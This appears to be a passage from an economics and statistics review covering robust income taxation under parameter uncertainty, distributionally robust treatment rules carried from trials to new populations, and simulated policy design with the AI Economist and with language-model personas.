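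Averaging over the uncertainty raises marginal rates on incomes above 100,000 dollars by about 7 percentage points, compared with the schedule that would be best if e were 0.57 for certain. It lowers average tax rates on lower incomes by 1 to 5 points.

A tax rise leaves more income at the top when the elasticity e is low than when it is high, so choosing the wrong rate loses more revenue when e is low. A government that maximises average revenue therefore gives low values of e more weight than their probabilities alone would suggest, which raises the top rate it chooses. With the economists' probabilities, a at 1.5 and a present rate of 40%, the rate that maximises average revenue is 60%, compared with 54% if e is known to be 0.57.

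This depends on the present rate being below the best one. If the present rate were too high, the reform would cut it, incomes would grow most where e is high, and the high values of e would get the extra weight.

Lockwood and colleagues estimate the average welfare gain from the new schedule at 0.7% of consumption, or 138 billion dollars a year. This estimate requires the budget to balance only on average across the possible values of e, so the government in effect moves money from states of the world where the tax raises a lot to states where it raises little. It is hard to see who would insure the government against a wrong elasticity. When transfers have to adjust to the revenue collected, rates on high incomes rise by 5 points instead of 7, and the gain drops to 0.2% of consumption, or 37 billion dollars. People can then end up worse off than under the schedule for e = 0.57 if the elasticity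 turns out to be very high.

In *When in Doubt, Tax More Progressively?*, Chang and Wu (2025) apply similar reasoning to different uncertainties, about households' preferences and how wages change over a lifetime. They use a Bayesian method to estimate a model of working lives from American data, which gives a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single best value. Allowing for the uncertainty widens the gap between the marginal rates of high-income and low-income households by 5.5 percentage points, mostly because of uncertainty about wages. They also find a sizeable welfare loss from not knowing the parameters, which is different from the gain that Lockwood and colleagues report from planning for uncertainty.

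Uncertainty about the distribution of wages can raise top tax rates. Suppose one person in a thousand earns over a million dollars, and the Pareto parameter a is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2. If it is 1.5, one person in a million earns over 100 million dollars. If it is 2, only one in ten million does. A government that averages the two distributions expects about 0.55 people per million to earn that much, nearly all of them from the case where a is 1.5. At very high incomes it should therefore set a rate close to the 73% that suits an a of 1.5, rather than the 70% that suits the average a of 1.75.

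### Guarding against a thinner tail

Bhandari and colleagues do the opposite and plan for a thinner tail than the data show. They use an approach that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into macroeconomics from engineering. The government starts with a benchmark distribution of ability, f, and imagines an opponent who sees its tax schedule and then replaces f with whatever other distribution would do the most harm. The opponent pays a penalty for moving away from f. The government solves

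max over T, min over m, of: welfare and revenue under the altered distribution + θ × E[m log m]

Here m(z) is the number of people of ability z in the altered distribution divided by the number in the benchmark, and E is the average over the benchmark. The relative entropy, E[m log m], is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart in data. As in the penalised criterion for decision makers who doubt all their models, a smaller weight θ makes the choice more cautious. A very large θ gives the ordinary Mirrlees problem, and a suitable intermediate θ gives the same answer as an uncertainty set of a given size.

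In the opponent's best reply, m(z) near the top is proportional to exp(−μT/θ), where T is the tax that a person of ability z pays and μ is the value of a dollar of revenue. Each extra dollar of tax therefore shrinks a group by the same proportion. If the worst case contains half as many people paying a million dollars in tax as the benchmark, it contains about a quarter as many paying two million and about a thousandth as many paying ten million.

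This thins any Pareto tail so much that, far enough up, the average income above a threshold is only slightly higher than the threshold. The value of a therefore grows without limit, and 1/(1 + a·e) falls towards zero. Bhandari and colleagues prove that the top rate tends to zero however thick the benchmark tail is and however small the doubt. The amount of doubt only determines the income at which rates start to fall.

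They also find that the best rate falls by about two thirds for each tenfold rise in income. If it fell more slowly, the highest earners would pay so much tax that the opponent would remove even more of them, and the best rate would then have to fall faster. If it fell more quickly, they would pay less, the opponent would leave most of them in place, and the rate could fall more slowly.

To decide how much uncertainty is reasonable, Bhandari and colleagues fitted a distribution to American incomes for each year from 1966 to 2015. For every run of five years, they found the smallest uncertainty set that contained all five distributions. They chose five years because a government might commit to a schedule for that long. Their main results use the smallest of these sets. In the table, average income is about 50,000 dollars.

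| Income | Marginal rate, benchmark trusted | Marginal rate, entropy penalty | Marginal rate, penalty that keeps a Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 times the average | 64% | 57.5% | 59% |
| 100 times the average | 70% | 41% | 59% |
| Limit as income grows | 71% | 0% | 58% |

With the entropy penalty, the schedule is hump-shaped and peaks at 57.5%. The last column shows a check that uses a different measure of distance, which makes the worst-case tail thinner but still Pareto. Both versions use the same fifty years of data, so whether the top rate is zero or 58% depends on the distance measure. The finding that doubt lowers the top rate is more robust, because it appears under both measures.

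Bhandari and colleagues report no overall welfare gain. The entropy version raises output by about 2% and cuts transfers to the poorest households by slightly more than 8%. If the benchmark is right, the tax also brings in an unplanned surplus of about 3% of national income. Protecting against a shortage of high earners therefore leaves the poorest with smaller transfers even if the shortage never happens.

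### When people can gamble with their income

The falling rates in that schedule create a different danger, which Vairo (2025) studies in *Robustly Optimal Income Taxation*. They can encourage people to take risks with their income. Suppose a tax takes 50% of the first 100,000 dollars and nothing above that. Someone who earns 100,000 pays 50,000. If she moves to a job that pays either nothing or 200,000 with equal chances, she still earns 100,000 on average but pays only 25,000 in tax on average. With a flat rate of 25%, she would pay 25,000 on average in either job. If the tax took nothing from the first 100,000 and 50% above that, she would pay nothing in the steady job and 25,000 on average in the risky one, so the tax would not encourage her to take the risk.

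In Vairo's model, the government knows some of the ways each worker can earn money but cannot rule out others, including risky ones. It values both revenue and workers' welfare, and it chooses the tax schedule with the best worst-case outcome, counting far-fetched possibilities as fully as plausible ones. In the worst case, a worker takes a gamble that raises her average take-home pay by just enough to make up for the extra effort, so she is no better off and the government loses revenue.

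Falling marginal rates make such gambles attractive. Vairo proves that there is always an optimal schedule whose marginal rates never fall, whatever the distribution of ability and however much the government cares about inequality. If all workers had the same opportunities, a single flat rate would be optimal. When opportunities differ, the government would like to charge abler workers a higher rate. It can't observe ability, but abler workers earn more on average even in the worst case, so it can use rising rates to tax them more heavily.

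This overturns a result from the Mirrlees model. In that model, if ability has a known upper limit, the best marginal rate on the highest earner is zero, because cutting the rate just above that person's income leads them to earn more and doesn't change what anyone else does. In Vairo's model, the cut makes the marginal rate fall as income rises, and workers further down may start gambling to reach the lower rate.

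The theorem also shows how to repair any schedule whose rates fall somewhere, by replacing it with the highest schedule that has no falling rates and never charges more than the old one. In the worst case, this reform lowers neither workers' welfare nor revenue. For a hump-shaped schedule, it would set a single rate on all incomes above some point below the peak.

Vairo gives no welfare gain in dollars, and the theorem does not determine how steeply rates should rise. Even a flat tax with a lump-sum payment counts as progressive under the theorem's definition. The workers in the model are indifferent to risk, so they will take any gamble that raises their average take-home pay net of effort. People who dislike risk would need a larger tax saving to take the same gamble.

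### Why the four results differ

| | What is uncertain | Criterion | Effect on high earners' marginal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockwood and colleagues | Elasticity of taxable income | Best average | Up 5 to 7 points |
| Chang and Wu | Preferences and wage changes | Best average | Gap between high and low earners up 5.5 points |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Distribution of ability | Worst case with an entropy penalty | Down, and falling towards zero |
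| Vairo | Ways of earning, including risky ones | Worst case with no penalty | Never fall as income rises |

The choice of criterion alone can reverse the result. In a second exercise, Bhandari and colleagues trust the distribution of ability but doubt the elasticity. Their benchmark comes from the same survey of economists that Lockwood and colleagues used, and assumes that high and low earners have the same mix of elasticities. The imagined opponent then gives the highest elasticities to the highest earners, who provide most of the revenue. The best marginal rate falls from about 68%, when the government trusts the benchmark, to 37% at 20 times average income and 24% at 100 times.

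Both findings can be true. Top rates rise when the government replaces a single known elasticity with a range it trusts, and fall when it stops trusting that range. The size of the fall depends on how much doubt is assumed. Bhandari and colleagues set the amount of doubt so that the worst-case elasticity at an income of 5 million dollars matches an estimate of 2.6 to 3.0 from California's 2012 tax rise. Top earners may respond differently to a national tax than to one state's.

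The simple top-bracket example shows the same split, with a again at 1.5 and a present rate of 40%. The averages use the survey's probabilities, and the worst case is over the survey's full range, from 0.1 to 2.5.

| Criterion | Top rate | Revenue change if e = 0.2 | If e = 0.4 | If e = 1.5 | On average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for e = 0.57 | 54% | +25% | +15% | −26% | +10% |
| Best average | 60% | +33% | +18% | −40% | +11% |
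| Best worst case | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The worst-case rule keeps the present tax rate, because that is the only rate whose revenue the government already knows. Any increase would lose money if e were 2.5, and any cut would lose money if e were 0.1. Averaging gives a rate 6 points higher than the best estimate does, but this raises average revenue by only about 1%, because the revenue curve is nearly flat around its peak. The higher rate also loses much more if e turns out to be 1.5.

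Worst-case analyses can also recommend opposite tax schedules if they guard against different errors. Tax rates that fall with income protect revenue if there are fewer high earners than expected, but they encourage gambling if workers can find risky ways to earn. Bhandari and colleagues leave gambling out of their model, while Vairo takes the spread of workers' known opportunities as given. A government guarding against both errors would need a model that includes both, and some judgement of which is more likely. Income statistics may not help much with that judgement. In the exercise with uncertain elasticities, the benchmark and the worst case produce almost the same distribution of income, but their best tax rates are very different.

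## Treatment rules carried from a trial to another population

A trial of a drug or a job programme measures how people respond, whereas a tax authority has to guess. But the trial measures only the response of its participants, and the officials who act on the result usually want to treat other people.

In the simplest trial, a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y₁ with the treatment and Y₀ without it, and researchers observe only one of them. The toss doesn't depend on a person's characteristics, so within any group with characteristics x, such as the young, the treated people resemble the untreated people. The difference between their average outcomes therefore estimates τ(x), the average of Y₁ − Y₀ in that group. A treatment rule π sets π(x) to 1 if people with characteristics x get the treatment and to 0 if they don't. Its gain over treating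 nobody is the average of π(X)τ(X) over people's characteristics X, and researchers choose the rule with the highest estimated gain among those they allow.

Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, point out that the usual guarantees for treatment rules learned from a trial cover only the population that supplied the data. The trial may have run under special conditions, or years before anyone adopts the rule. It may have recruited an unrepresentative group, or measured test scores when the government cares about education more broadly.

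### When the mix of people matters

Suppose a treatment raises a young person's health score by 2 and lowers an old person's by 1. The best rule that can use age treats the young and leaves out the old. A covariate shift, here a different mix of ages, changes how much this rule improves health but never makes another rule better.

Sometimes one decision must cover everyone, as when a town decides whether to add something to its water. If a share s of the people are young and gain 2 each, while the rest lose 1 each, treating everyone gains 2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1 per person on average.

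| Share of young people | Gain from treating everyone | Gain from treating only the young |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 30% | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | −0.7 | 0.2 |

Suppose a treatment raises the outcome by 2 for young people and lowers it by 1 for older people, and the choice is between treating everyone and treating nobody. If half the people in the trial were young, the average gain is 0.5, so a rule based on the trial recommends treating everyone. In a town where 40% are young, the average gain is 0.2, which is 0.3 less than the trial predicted, but regret is zero because treating everyone is still better than treating nobody. If less than a third of the town is young, treating everyone is the wrong decision, and regret grows by 0.03 for each percentage point the young share falls below one third.

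Most real rules fall between these two. A hospital may want a rule that fits on a card, or may have to leave out characteristics such as sex for fairness. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, note that the best rule within such a restricted set can change even if only the mix of people changes.

A budget can also make the best treatment rule depend on the population. Suppose a treatment benefits the young by 2 and the middle-aged by 1 but harms the old by 1, and the clinic can treat only 40% of people. If the trial population is 20% young and 40% middle-aged, the best rule treats all the young and half the middle-aged. In a town that is 40% young and 40% middle-aged, that rule would treat 60% of people and exceed the budget. The clinic should keep the same order of priority there but treat only the young.

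Even an unrestricted rule can perform poorly in a new population if some group was rare in the trial. Blanchet and colleagues give the example of educated rural women over fifty. A wrong decision for them has little effect on the average outcome in the trial population, so a rule chosen for its performance there may treat them wrongly, and the mistake does more harm where there are many such women. A larger trial would correct this error, so it isn't misspecification in the sense used here, but it carries over to the new population in the same way.

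If the new population differs from the trial only in its mix of people, the planner can correct for this without a new trial. Each participant is weighted by their group's share of the new population divided by its share of the trial. Suppose 50% of participants were young but only 30% of the town is, and treatment helps each young person by 2 units and harms each old person by 1. Each young participant then counts 0.6 times and each old one 1.4 times. The weighted average gain from treating everyone is 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 × 1.4 × 1 = −0.1, which is the true average for the town. A census can supply the town's shares. The method fails if the trial included nobody from some group in the town, and its estimates are noisy if the trial included very few.

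### Shifts in outcomes that leave the best rule unchanged

A census cannot show whether young people in the new town respond to the treatment as the young participants did. To study such differences, known as concept shifts, Adjaho and Christensen consider every population within a Wasserstein distance ε of the trial's. This allows people's potential outcomes to change by up to ε per person on average. The average treatment effect in these populations can also differ from the trial's by up to ε.

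Suppose first that the opponent can change outcomes but not characteristics. The opponent does most harm by lowering each person's outcome under the treatment the rule assigns. Each unit of alteration then lowers welfare by one unit, whatever the rule. Unless outcomes reach their lowest possible value, every rule's worst-case welfare is therefore its value in the trial minus ε, so the rule that does best in the trial also does best in the worst case.

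In the example, suppose untreated people score 10 on average and there are equal numbers of young and old. Treating only the young then gives an average of 11, treating everyone gives 10.5 and treating nobody gives 10. If ε is 0.6, the worst cases are 10.4, 9.9 and 9.4 respectively. The result also holds after a known shift in characteristics, once the planner has corrected for it.

When the goal is the gain over treating nobody, the rule that is best in the trial stays optimal only while ε, the size of the allowed shift between populations, does not exceed that rule's gain in the trial. Treating only the young gains 1 in the trial, so if ε is 1.2 its worst-case gain is −0.2. Treating nobody gains zero in every population, so it is the cautious choice. Adjaho and Christensen write that the trial-optimal rule stays optimal under this criterion for any ε, but by their own formula the worst-case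 gain from treating nobody is zero. This limit on ε does not apply when the goal is the average outcome itself, because untreated people's outcomes can then get worse too, which makes treating nobody just as risky as treating.

If the opponent can also change people's characteristics, the trial-optimal rule may no longer rank first. The ranking depends on how treatment effects vary, both between groups and among people with the same characteristics. Suppose the opponent must use one unit of alteration to change a treated patient's characteristics so that the rule no longer treats that patient. If every patient gains 1 from the treatment, this does no more harm than lowering outcomes directly. If half the patients gain 6 and half lose 4, the average gain is still 1, but the opponent can target the patients who gain 6 and do six times the harm with the same amount of alteration. A trial generally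 cannot distinguish these two cases, because it never shows the same person's outcome both with and without treatment. Adjaho and Christensen therefore derive upper and lower bounds on the worst case.

Adjaho and Christensen apply the method to an experiment by McKenzie and Puerto on business training for women who run firms in rural Kenya. The experiment followed the firms for four years, long enough for conditions to change before any government could act on the results. Adjaho and Christensen plot the worst-case welfare of several training rules as ε grows. Their findings support the theory that variation in treatment effects affects how well a rule carries over, and they suggest that other researchers publish similar plots as a stress test.

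### The worst case within a Kullback-Leibler ball

Blanchet and colleagues also let the opponent change characteristics and outcomes together, but they limit how far the new population can diverge from the trial population, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the relative entropy that Bhandari and colleagues used for the distribution of earning ability. The uncertainty set, or ball, contains every population whose divergence from the trial's is at most the radius δ.

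The ball contains infinitely many populations, but finding the worst one takes a search over a single number, α. A rule's lowest average outcome anywhere in the ball equals

sup over α ≥ 0 of: −α log E[exp(−Y/α)] − αδ

Y is the outcome a person gets under the rule, and E is the average over the trial population. α determines how much more common bad outcomes are in the worst population than in the trial. In the worst population, the frequency of each outcome is its frequency in the trial multiplied by exp(−Y/α), then rescaled so that the frequencies add up to one. When α is small, bad outcomes dominate, and when α is large, the population is almost the same as the trial's. For any α, the formula gives a lower bound on the average outcome in every population in the ball. The supremum is the highest of these bounds, and it equals the average outcome in the worst population.

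Take a treatment that raises the health score by 10 in half of patients and does nothing for the rest, so that its average is 5. With δ at 0.1, the formula gives:

| α | −α log E[exp(−Y/α)] | αδ | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 2.33 |
| 10.6 | 3.86 | 1.06 | 2.80 |
| 20 | 4.38 | 2.00 | 2.38 |
| 50 | 4.75 | 5.00 | −0.25 |

The worst case is 2.80, at an α of about 10.6, in a population where the treatment works for 28% of patients instead of 50%. If a rival treatment raised every patient's score by exactly 4, its worst case would be 4 at any radius, because the ball contains only populations made of outcomes that occurred in the trial. An ordinary rule would pick the first treatment, but the robust rule would switch to the rival once δ exceeded 0.02.

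When the radius δ is small, the worst-case average outcome is roughly the ordinary average minus √(2δ) standard deviations, so robust rules favour treatments whose outcomes vary less. Blanchet and colleagues simulated three treatments whose outcomes had standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and learned rules from 5,000 records with δ = 0.2. The robust rule assigned the least variable treatment more often than the ordinary rule did, and the most variable treatment less often.

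The robust rule's preference for treatments with steady results is sensible if patients' outcomes vary because of a hidden trait that may be more or less common elsewhere. If outcomes vary by chance, a treatment with variable results will carry over as well as a steady one, and the robust rule gives up part of the average gain without any benefit. The formula does not distinguish between these cases. It also assumes that a treatment that gave everyone the same result in the trial will give that result elsewhere, although a change in dosage or equipment could alter it for everyone. Adjaho and Christensen chose the Wasserstein distance partly because it allows outcomes that never occurred in the trial. The two approaches can rank rules differently on the same data, since in Adjaho and Christensen's analysis a shift in outcomes alone never changes the ranking of rules by worst-case welfare.

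### Guarding only against what a census cannot show

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two populations is the sum of a part for the mix of people and a part for how people of each kind respond. If a treatment rule is chosen for its worst case over all populations within a fixed divergence of the trial population, that worst case can combine the two kinds of change in whatever way does most harm. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, argue that much of this caution is unnecessary, because the planner can usually see the mix of people in the new population and needs to guard only against changes in how they respond.

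The difference can reverse a decision. In the earlier example, the treatment must go to everyone or no one. Suppose its results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +2 for the young and −1 for the old. Untreated people do not change, so the treatment is worth giving if its value is above zero. The radius is again 0.1.

| What the planner assumes | Value of treating everyone | Decision |
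|---|---|---|
| Half are young, responses as in the trial | 0.50 | Treat |
| Half are young, worst case over responses | 0.05 | Treat |
| Worst case over mix and responses together | −0.30 | Do not treat |
| 30% are young, worst case over responses | −0.55 | Do not treat |

In the third row, the planner rejects a treatment because the town might have few young people, even if a census would show that half are young. In the fourth row, the census shows that only 30% are young, and the treatment fails for a reason the planner can check.

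Wang and colleagues solve a version of the formula for each kind of person, with a separate α for each, and then average the results over the mix of people. They extend the method to correct for covariate shift by weighting participants as described above. They also prove that regret, measured by worst-case value, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, and that no method can improve on this rate.

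The main simulation reused the three treatments of Blanchet and colleagues and kept the mix of people unchanged. It compared the proposed rule with a more cautious one that guards against shifts in both the mix of people and their outcomes. With 19,500 records and a radius of 0.1, the worst-case value was 0.168 for the proposed rule and 0.062 for the cautious one. The proposed rule directly optimises that measure, so it should score higher on it. A second test altered the outcomes at random in 100 test populations and recorded each rule's lowest average. The proposed rule scored 0.217 and the cautious one 0.202, an advantage of about 7%.

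Wang and colleagues also used a large French experiment that randomly assigned unemployed people to intensive counselling from a public agency or from private firms. The rule chose between the two to get people back to work within six months. Their rule again had the higher worst-case value, but they computed that value from the experiment's own data, so the result does not show how either rule would perform with job seekers in another year or country.

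In *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Mandal (October 2026) assumes that the treatment effect for each kind of person is fixed and guards only against the worst-case change in how common each kind is. This suits a planner who must write the rule before knowing where it will apply.

Mandal's data come from ordinary records, in which a doctor or an official decided who got the treatment. The treated may then differ from the untreated, so the method needs a model m of outcomes and a model e of the chance that each person received the treatment. It gives each person a score:

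Γ = m(X, 1) − m(X, 0) + (W − e) / (e(1 − e)) × (Y − m(X, W))

Suppose the outcome model predicts 5 with the treatment and 3 without it for a woman who had an 80% chance of being treated. She was treated, and her outcome was 6. Her score is the predicted effect of 2 plus the prediction error of 1 divided by her chance of treatment, or 2 + 1/0.8 = 3.25. When these scores are averaged over many people, the errors of the outcome model and the treatment-probability model multiply, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate. If something missing from the records influenced who got treated, the estimate is biased, and Mandal warns that the uncertainty set then surrounds the wrong population.

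Mandal proves that regret can shrink faster than 1/√n, and at best almost as fast as 1/n, when few people have treatment effects close to zero. The proof assumes that the allowed rules include the one that treats exactly the people with positive effects. That rule is best for every mix of people, as with the young and the old. The robust and ordinary methods therefore target the same rule, and robustness can help only by reducing estimation errors in groups that might become more common.

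The accompanying experiment simulates welfare recipients in six Californian counties, modelled on GAIN, a real welfare-to-work programme. Mandal learned rules from 400 people in each of three counties and tested them on the other three. The simulation reverses the effect of schooling between the two sets, so a rule that is right in Riverside picks the wrong people in Alameda. At the average age, the programme raises the chance of employment for someone with 14 years of schooling by 36 percentage points in Riverside and lowers it by about 15 points in Alameda. For someone with 10 years, it lowers the chance by 12 points in Riverside and raises it by about 25 in Alameda.

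One robust rule maximised the average result among the 30% of people for whom it works worst. It clearly beat the ordinary rule in Alameda and Butte. Mandal's theory cannot explain this, because the theory holds treatment effects fixed and the simulation reverses them. The robust rule also did better in the three counties that supplied the data, where nothing had shifted, so part of its advantage may come from fitting the noise in 1,200 records less closely.

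### Choosing the radius

All these methods require a radius, δ, that trials do not provide. Wang and colleagues call this a limitation of their own method and similar ones. If δ is too small, the robust rule is nearly the same as the ordinary one, and if it is too large, the rule gives up gains to guard against populations it will never be applied to.

The table below shows what the number means for a treatment that works for half the patients in a trial. When the ball covers the mix of people, the same figures show how far a group that makes up half the population could shrink.

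| Radius δ | Lowest success rate in the ball |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.4 | 9% |

The simulations use large radii by this standard. Blanchet and colleagues set δ to 0.2, Wang and colleagues used values from 0.05 to 0.2, and Mandal used 0.4.

Blanchet and colleagues suggest two ways to choose δ, one of which is to measure how much existing places differ from one another. They apply their method to an experiment that encouraged people to vote in Michigan's August 2006 primary election and recorded turnout in many cities. A campaign that moves to a new city can estimate δ from the differences among those cities. If the same letter produced a turnout of 30% in one city and 35% in another, the divergence would be only about 0.006, although differences in the mix of voters would add to it. The method works if the new city differs from the others in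 the way that they differ from one another, but it doesn't protect against something that has never happened in any of them.

The other way to choose the radius is to start from how much value the planner is willing to risk giving up. The planner computes the best worst-case value for a range of radii and takes the largest radius that lowers this value by no more than that amount. If the new population is the same as the trial population, the planner loses less than this amount, because the robust rule does better there than in its worst case.

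The example of the two treatments shows a weakness in setting the radius by how much the planner is willing to give up. The ordinary treatment averages 5 and the certain treatment gives 4. A planner willing to give up 0.5 gets a radius of 0.005, at which the robust rule still picks the ordinary treatment, so the planner gains no protection. A planner willing to give up 1 can have any radius, since the certain treatment never falls below 4. The amount a planner will give up may have little to do with how different the next town is.

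The radius ε in Adjaho and Christensen is easier to interpret because it limits how much average outcomes can change, in the units of the outcome. It also limits the change in the average for untreated people, which is often known in both places. If 20% of job seekers without counselling find work within six months in the trial region and 26% do in the new one, ε must be at least 0.06. It may need to be larger, since the effect of counselling could differ between the regions by more than the rate without counselling does.

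Mandal proposes setting the radius of the uncertainty set from a small sample in the target population, or from the variation among sites in a multi-site trial, and leaves the details to future work. The sample would probably be more useful than the radius, because measuring how some people in the target population respond to the treatment removes much of the uncertainty that the set represents. Robust rules are most useful when nobody can collect such outcomes before the decision, but planners then also have the least evidence for choosing a radius.

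### How a rule goes out of date

Many governments that pay cash to poor households cannot observe their incomes, so they use a proxy means test, a formula that predicts poverty from facts such as household size and roof material. The formula can lose accuracy as the population changes, and repeated surveys can show how quickly. If accuracy fell by one to two percentage points a year, a formula kept for five years would lose five to ten points.

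The loss can have two causes. One is concept shift, in which the link between a household's characteristics and its poverty changes. A mobile phone, for instance, may once have marked a family as well off but later have no relation to its income. The other is old records. Even an up-to-date formula can misjudge a family if it uses the roof and number of children an official recorded six years ago. A new survey of a few thousand households is enough to refit the formula, but correcting the records means going back to every household on the register.

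## Public policies chosen on simulated people

A government facing a new disease can try thousands of policies on a simulated country and adopt the one that does best, since it cannot run a trial of every possible lockdown. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) took this approach to the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*. They used the AI Economist, a system from the software company Salesforce that had earlier designed income taxes for a simulated economy.

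### A pandemic replayed in a simulator

In the simulator, the 50 states and Washington, D.C. each choose how strict their public health rules are, on a ten-point scale. The federal government chooses a payment of up to 55 dollars per person per day. Each state has its own epidemic, which follows the standard model that sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered. Stricter rules slow transmission 29 days later and temporarily raise unemployment.

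Trott and colleagues fitted these relationships to 2020 data on deaths, unemployment and the rules that states imposed. When they ran the simulator with the states' actual rules, it reproduced 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths in early 2021, a period they had left out of the fitting.

Each government's welfare score is a weighted average of a health index, which falls with deaths, and an economic index, which rises with output. To set the weights, Trott and colleagues assumed that each real government had achieved the balance it wanted between the two.

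The simulated governments then learned their policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that raise its score. Training the federal and state policies at the same time is unstable, because a change in federal payments changes the best policy for every state. Trott and colleagues therefore kept the federal policy almost random at first, so that the simulated states learned to handle many levels of payment, and made it less random later.

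The learned state rules were stricter than the real ones at the start and relaxed sooner. In the simulator they led to considerably fewer deaths and somewhat higher unemployment. The federal welfare score was 4.7% higher than under the real policies, and 33 of the 51 states also scored higher. Federal payments fell from 630 billion dollars to an average of 35 billion.

All of these gains were measured in the same simulator that trained the policies, a practice that Bastani and colleagues criticised in management research. Trott and colleagues tested how much the gains depended on the simulator's fit by changing it after training. They made the rules up to 15% more or less effective at slowing transmission, and unemployment up to 50% more or less responsive to the rules. The learned policies still beat the real ones over most of that range, and lost their lead only when the changes were large.

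The policies tolerate moderate errors in two parameters if everything else in the simulator is right. The test compares them with what governments actually did, not with the best policy for each altered simulator, so it doesn't measure regret.

This test also cannot detect errors in the model's structure. Making the rules 15% less effective weakens them equally in every state and month. If people tire of restrictions, the rules would work well in the first month and badly in the tenth, and no single multiplier reproduces that. Infections also never cross state lines in this simulator, and no multiplier changes that. The fit may also attribute to the rules caution that people would have shown anyway because their neighbours were dying. If half the apparent effect was voluntary caution, the correct multiplier would be 0.5, far outside the range tested. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that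 no data exist to rule out such a spurious link.

The cut in federal payments shows how a structural assumption can decide a recommendation. In the simulator, a payment adds to a state's output, but the federal borrowing cost is at least as large as the gain. A payment can therefore raise the federal score only by making states willing to accept stricter rules, so the amount an optimised policy pays depends on how much the federal government values those rules. The optimised policy paid very little with the original weights, but payments averaged 4.4 trillion dollars when Trott and colleagues made health count four times as much relative to the economy in the federal score. Because the simulator treats everyone in a state as affected alike, neither amount takes account of unequal hardship within a state, and changing the two parameters would not alter that. Trott and colleagues call the work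 a proof of concept and do not endorse using its policies.

### Why a simulated experiment is not a trial

Unlike epidemic models, language models can represent how people react to the wording of a letter, and researchers now use them to simulate the public. They write a short persona, such as "a 30-year-old man", add a message or a policy, and ask the model to answer as that person would. If they give the same personas two different policies, the result looks like a randomised trial.

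Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that it is closer to an observational study. Their team, from Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the fact that a persona leaves most of a person unspecified. Let L be the traits in the persona, X all the person's traits, A the policy and Y the response. A real trial measures

average response to policy a = sum over x of E[Y | a, x] × P(x | L)

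The policy cannot change who the participants already were, so P(x | L) is the same for both groups. A language model generates its answer from the whole prompt, including the policy, which gives

average response to policy a = sum over x of E[Y | a, x] × P(x | a, L)

The mix of simulated people depends on the policy, because different sorts of people meet different policies in the model's training text and the model reproduces that association. Lin and colleagues give the example of two health coaches, one of whom uses technical language. The model may simulate the same 30-year-old man as a serious athlete when he talks to the technical coach and as a less active man when he talks to the other.

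Prices work the same way. Suppose a town is thinking of raising the entry fee for its swimming pool from 10 to 15 dollars to increase revenue. Half the residents are well off, and 90% of them would visit at 10 dollars and 80% at 15. Among the rest, 50% would visit at 10 dollars and 10% at 15. The town asks a language model to play residents, and at 15 dollars, 80% of the simulated residents are well off.

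| Fee | Real visits | Real revenue per resident | Simulated visits | Simulated revenue per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 70% | 7.00 | 70% | 7.00 |
| 15 dollars | 45% | 6.75 | 66% | 9.90 |

The simulation predicts that the higher fee will raise revenue by 41%, when in fact it lowers it slightly. Every simulated resident behaves exactly as a real resident of the same kind would. The error is a covariate shift that the policy itself produces, but only inside the model. (A performative effect would change the real residents.)

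Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this kind of drift with real products. They asked the language model GPT-4o mini about 40 grocery items at prices from zero to twice the normal one. When they raised an item's price, the price the simulated shopper reported paying last time also rose, as did the price of a rival product, and the item's expiry date changed. About 1,000 people answered the same purchase questions, and their demand fell as prices rose. Simulated demand rose at first and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. A seller who optimised on the simulated curve would think some price increases bring in more customers.

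### Detecting the drift and reducing it

Lin and colleagues detect drift with negative controls, questions whose answers the policy should not affect, such as a question about a person's race. They measure the gap between the two groups' answers by total variation distance, the share of people in one group they would have to replace to make the distributions match.

The experiments used six language models. In one, simulated Americans read a statement for or against stricter border enforcement, then rated illegal immigration as a high or low priority. In two others, they talked to an assistant that praised or criticised a book or a film. The control answers differed substantially between groups in most cases.

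Some of that difference may not be drift. Chance alone would make the distance greater than zero, and several control questions in the immigration experiment asked for opinions on matters like gun violence, which a political statement might shift slightly in real people too. The estimated effects are better evidence of drift. They changed as Lin and colleagues specified more of each persona's traits and then levelled off, which shouldn't happen if the two groups had matched from the start.

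The proposed repair works in rounds:

1. Run the experiment and ask the simulated people in both groups about further traits, such as religion or reading habits.
2. For each persona, pick one of the answers at random from the two groups pooled together.
3. Write that answer into the persona for both groups and run the experiment again, until the control answers are close enough.

In the pool example, the town would write each resident's finances into the persona before mentioning a fee. Specifying such traits reduced drift for many of the models, though hardly at all for GPT-OSS-20B. In the immigration experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status increased drift for several models, while questions aimed at the topic reduced it. Researchers usually build personas from those general demographic facts. Such personas can also misrepresent the public before any policy enters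 the prompt. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Generated Persona Is a Promise with a Catch* that these personas led to large errors in forecasts of US presidential elections.

Gui and Toubia are more wary of adding detail, because if the prompt gives the price of a rival product, the simulated shopper pays it more attention than real shoppers do. They recommend telling the model how the experiment works, including that the researcher varies the price, so that a high price carries no information about the shop or the shopper. Experimenters normally hide this from human participants, who may otherwise try to please them. In Gui and Toubia's tests, disclosing the design improved the results for every model.

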